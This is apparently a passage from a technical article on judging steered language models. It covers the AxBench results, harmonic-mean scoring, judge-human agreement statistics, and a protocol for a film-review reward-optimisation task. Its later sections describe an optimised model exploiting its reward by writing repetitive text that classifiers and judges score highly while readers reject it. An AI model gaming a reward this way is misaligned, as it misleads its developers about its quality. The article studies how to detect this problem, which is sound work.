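The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings $c$, $i$ and $f$:

$$H=\frac{3}{\frac1c+\frac1i+\frac1f}$$

As any rating approaches zero, its reciprocal grows without limit and $H$ approaches zero, so the score is defined as zero when any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0 have an ordinary average of 1.33 but a harmonic mean of 0. Ratings of 1, 1 and 1 have an ordinary average and a harmonic mean of 1, and ratings of 2, 2 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 1.5.

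Like Krishna and colleagues' product, the harmonic mean has to be calculated for each answer before averaging. If half the answers are rated 2, 2 and 0 and the other half 0, 2 and 2, the harmonic means average 0, whereas averaging the ratings first would give 1.2.

Castillo and colleagues' results show why the concept rating is not enough by itself. When they steered Pythia-2.8B by adding a vector to its activations, its concept rating was 1.11, compared with 0.45 when they prompted the same model. But the steered text's instruction rating was 0.15 and its fluency rating was 0.03. The judge was finding words related to the concept in incoherent text.

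AxBench tested versions of Google's Gemma 2 with two and nine billion parameters. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues chose the strength for each concept on five instructions and reported the score on five others. This prevents lucky answers from inflating the result, but it doesn't remove bias in the judge, because the same judge rated both sets.

| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
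|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT (training small edits to the activations) | 0.741 |
| LoRA (training a small set of added weights) | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (training one direction to detect and steer a concept) | 0.543 |
| Difference in means (adding the average difference between texts with and without the concept) | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder (adding a feature learned without labels) | 0.165 |

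Prompting did best, and its lead was larger on the nine-billion-parameter model, where it scored about 1.07. For every method with an adjustable strength, increasing the strength lowered the instruction rating.

The benchmark also measured how well each method could detect a concept. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, had an average AUROC of 0.940, where AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random text with the concept higher than a random text without it. When Wu and colleagues used the same probes' directions for steering, the average steering score was 0.098. A probe that detects a concept well can therefore steer text poorly, and using a classifier as a reward carries the same risk.

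The low score of the sparse autoencoders is disputed. Wu and colleagues attribute it partly to poor descriptions of the features, which a language model had written. A later paper, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that these autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. It prints randomly chosen outputs as a check for obvious flaws in the benchmark, and the rest are available, so readers can examine the text as well as the judge's scores.

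### How well do judges agree with people?

Researchers often justify an LLM judge by reporting its agreement with human labels, but these figures depend heavily on how they were obtained.

| Study | What was rated | Human raters | Texts | Agreement with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Fluency, 1 to 5 | Two authors, who discussed disagreements | 100 | 73% |
| *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* | Normal, concept-related or corrupted | One annotator | 102 | 94% |
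| Castillo and colleagues | Fluency, 0 to 2 | Three annotators | 150 | 42% |
| Castillo and colleagues | Concept, 0 to 2 | Three annotators | 150 | 60% |

The 94% agreement comes from *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, only had to choose among three labels, and it labelled half of the texts as corrupted. Corrupted text is easy to recognise, and the annotator agreed with 98% of those labels, compared with 84% of the "normal" labels. A sample with more normal text would probably have produced lower overall agreement.

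Zhou and colleagues had a harder task, since there is no sharp line between a fluency of 3 and 4. Agreement was 55% for texts that the judge had given a 3 and at least 78% at the extremes. But their procedure was also more lenient. Annotators saw the judge's score and marked whether they agreed with it, which makes it easy to accept a score that is only roughly right. Castillo and colleagues' annotators did not see the judge's ratings, and they matched its fluency ratings far less often, although there were only three to choose from. The judges, prompts and texts also differed, so the procedure may explain only part of the difference in agreement.

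Raw agreement also includes matches that would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both raters kept their overall proportions of each rating but assigned them independently. In the study by Castillo and colleagues, the published counts give a $p_e$ of 33% for both concept and fluency, so kappa is 0.40 for concept but only 0.14 for fluency.

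The weak result for fluency came mostly from the judge's strictness. People gave 88 of the 150 texts the top rating, and the judge gave 73 of those a 1. A consistently strict judge can still rank methods correctly, and the average human rating rose with the judge's rating. False zeros are more harmful because, under a harmonic mean, a single zero makes a text's overall score zero. The judge gave nine texts a zero for fluency, and people gave four of those a 1.

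Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Castillo and colleagues' annotators agreed with each other on concept ratings 54% of the time, slightly less often than they agreed with the judge. On fluency, they agreed with each other 59% of the time, which was more often than they agreed with the judge.

Kappa can also mislead when annotators give nearly every item the same verdict. Zhou and colleagues' two annotators agreed 98% of the time on whether the judge's sentiment labels were correct, but kappa was about zero. Both accepted almost every label, so nearly all of that agreement would be expected by chance. The judge may well be excellent at sentiment, but the sample contained too few errors to show whether the annotators would identify the same ones.

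### Why agreement can fail on optimised text

Like calibration, a judge's agreement with people on ordinary samples may not carry over to text from a heavily optimised model. Suppose a judge accepts every review that repeats praise, while readers reject all such reviews, and is right about 96% of other reviews. If repetitive reviews make up 1% of the validation sample, the judge's accuracy is 0.99 × 0.96, or 95%. If optimisation raises their share to 60%, the same judge's accuracy falls to 0.40 × 0.96, or 38%.

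Perplexity, one of Zhou and colleagues' quality measures, also failed for one of their four models. For the other three, lower perplexity went with higher fluency ratings from the judge, with Spearman correlations between −0.77 and −0.88. For LLaDA, the correlation was 0.21, in the wrong direction, because strong steering had made its text repetitive. The share of distinct word pairs correlated with fluency at 0.93 for LLaDA but showed no relation to it for another model, MDLM. A diversity measure can therefore detect one kind of failure and miss others.

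A validation sample that varies widely in quality can also make a judge look better than it will be in use. Almost any judge can distinguish a good review from gibberish, which produces a high correlation. But the developer may need to compare two checkpoints whose reviews are all fluent and positive, and those differences are much harder to rate.

The validation sample should come from the steered model, at the steering strengths the developer is considering. Castillo and colleagues included texts from several steering strengths and from prompts under attack, and Welbl and colleagues had people rate text after each intervention.

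### A protocol for the film-review task

Suppose a developer is training a small model to write positive continuations of film reviews, with a zero-shot classifier as the reward. The developer wants to know how far the training can go before it stops benefiting readers.

The developer first saves the model at several reward levels, for example when the average attribute score reaches 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 and 0.99. These saved versions and the base model each continue the same 200 review openings, none of which appeared in training. The developer keeps the first continuation of each opening, because choosing good ones would change what the test measures. If the product will use best-of-N sampling, the test should use it too.

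Next, the developer shuffles the 1,000 texts and hides their sources and scores. Three people read each text and answer two separate questions: is the review positive, and is it a readable continuation of the opening? The developer accepts a text if at least two readers answer yes to both. At the earlier price, the 3,000 readings would cost about $250, and at a minute each they would take 50 hours.

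A held-out classifier and an LLM judge score the same texts. The developer also measures diversity across each set of 200, for instance by dividing the number of different adjacent word pairs by the total number of pairs. If the model wrote the same 40-word review 200 times, there would be 39 different pairs among 7,800, a ratio of 0.005. Calculating the ratio separately for each text and averaging would miss the repetition. The texts should have the same length in every set, because longer texts repeat more pairs.

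The results might look like this invented example.

| Average reward | Held-out classifier | Judge accepts | Readers accept | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (base model) | 0.51 | 44% | 42% | 0.71 |
| 0.70 | 0.68 | 61% | 58% | 0.68 |
| 0.85 | 0.82 | 72% | 66% | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 74% | 51% | 0.37 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 70% | 24% | 0.12 |

Readers' acceptance peaks at a reward of 0.85. The held-out classifier's score keeps rising with the reward, so the classifier evidently shares many of the reward's errors. The judge does a little better, but the gap between its scores and the readers' grows from 6 points at a reward of 0.85 to 46 points at 0.99. Selecting by the judge's score would have picked the version at 0.95. The drop in distinct word pairs is a useful warning, but it does not show where quality begins to fall.

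The standard error is about 5 points for samples of this size, so the fall from 66% to 51% is very unlikely to be chance, but the rise from 58% to 66% could be. If the developer needs to choose between the 58% and 66% versions, it is better to spend the money on more texts from those two than on another reward level.

The judge can stretch the human labels further. If it scores a large sample of $N$ texts from one version, and people label a random $n$ texts from the same version, the corrected acceptance rate is

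$$\hat q=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}h(x_k)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-h(x_j)\big)$$

where $h$ is the judge's verdict and $y$ is the readers', each 1 for accept and 0 for reject. At a reward of 0.85, the judge accepted 72% of the labelled texts and the readers accepted 66%, so the correction is −6 points. If the judge accepts 73% of 5,000 further texts, the estimate is 67%. If the judge and the readers disagree on 14% of texts, the standard error falls from about 3.3 points to 2.7. The correction applies only to that version. Using it at a reward of 0.99 would leave 40 points of error.

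Finally, the developer generates new texts from the chosen version, using new openings, and has people rate them in the same way. The earlier ratings tend to overstate how good that version is, because it was chosen for scoring highest (the winner's curse). If five versions were equally good, the top scorer would appear about 4 points better than it was. The same raters should also read reviews from a capable model that has only been prompted to write something positive. Prompting beat every other method in AxBench, and the steered model may not beat it either.
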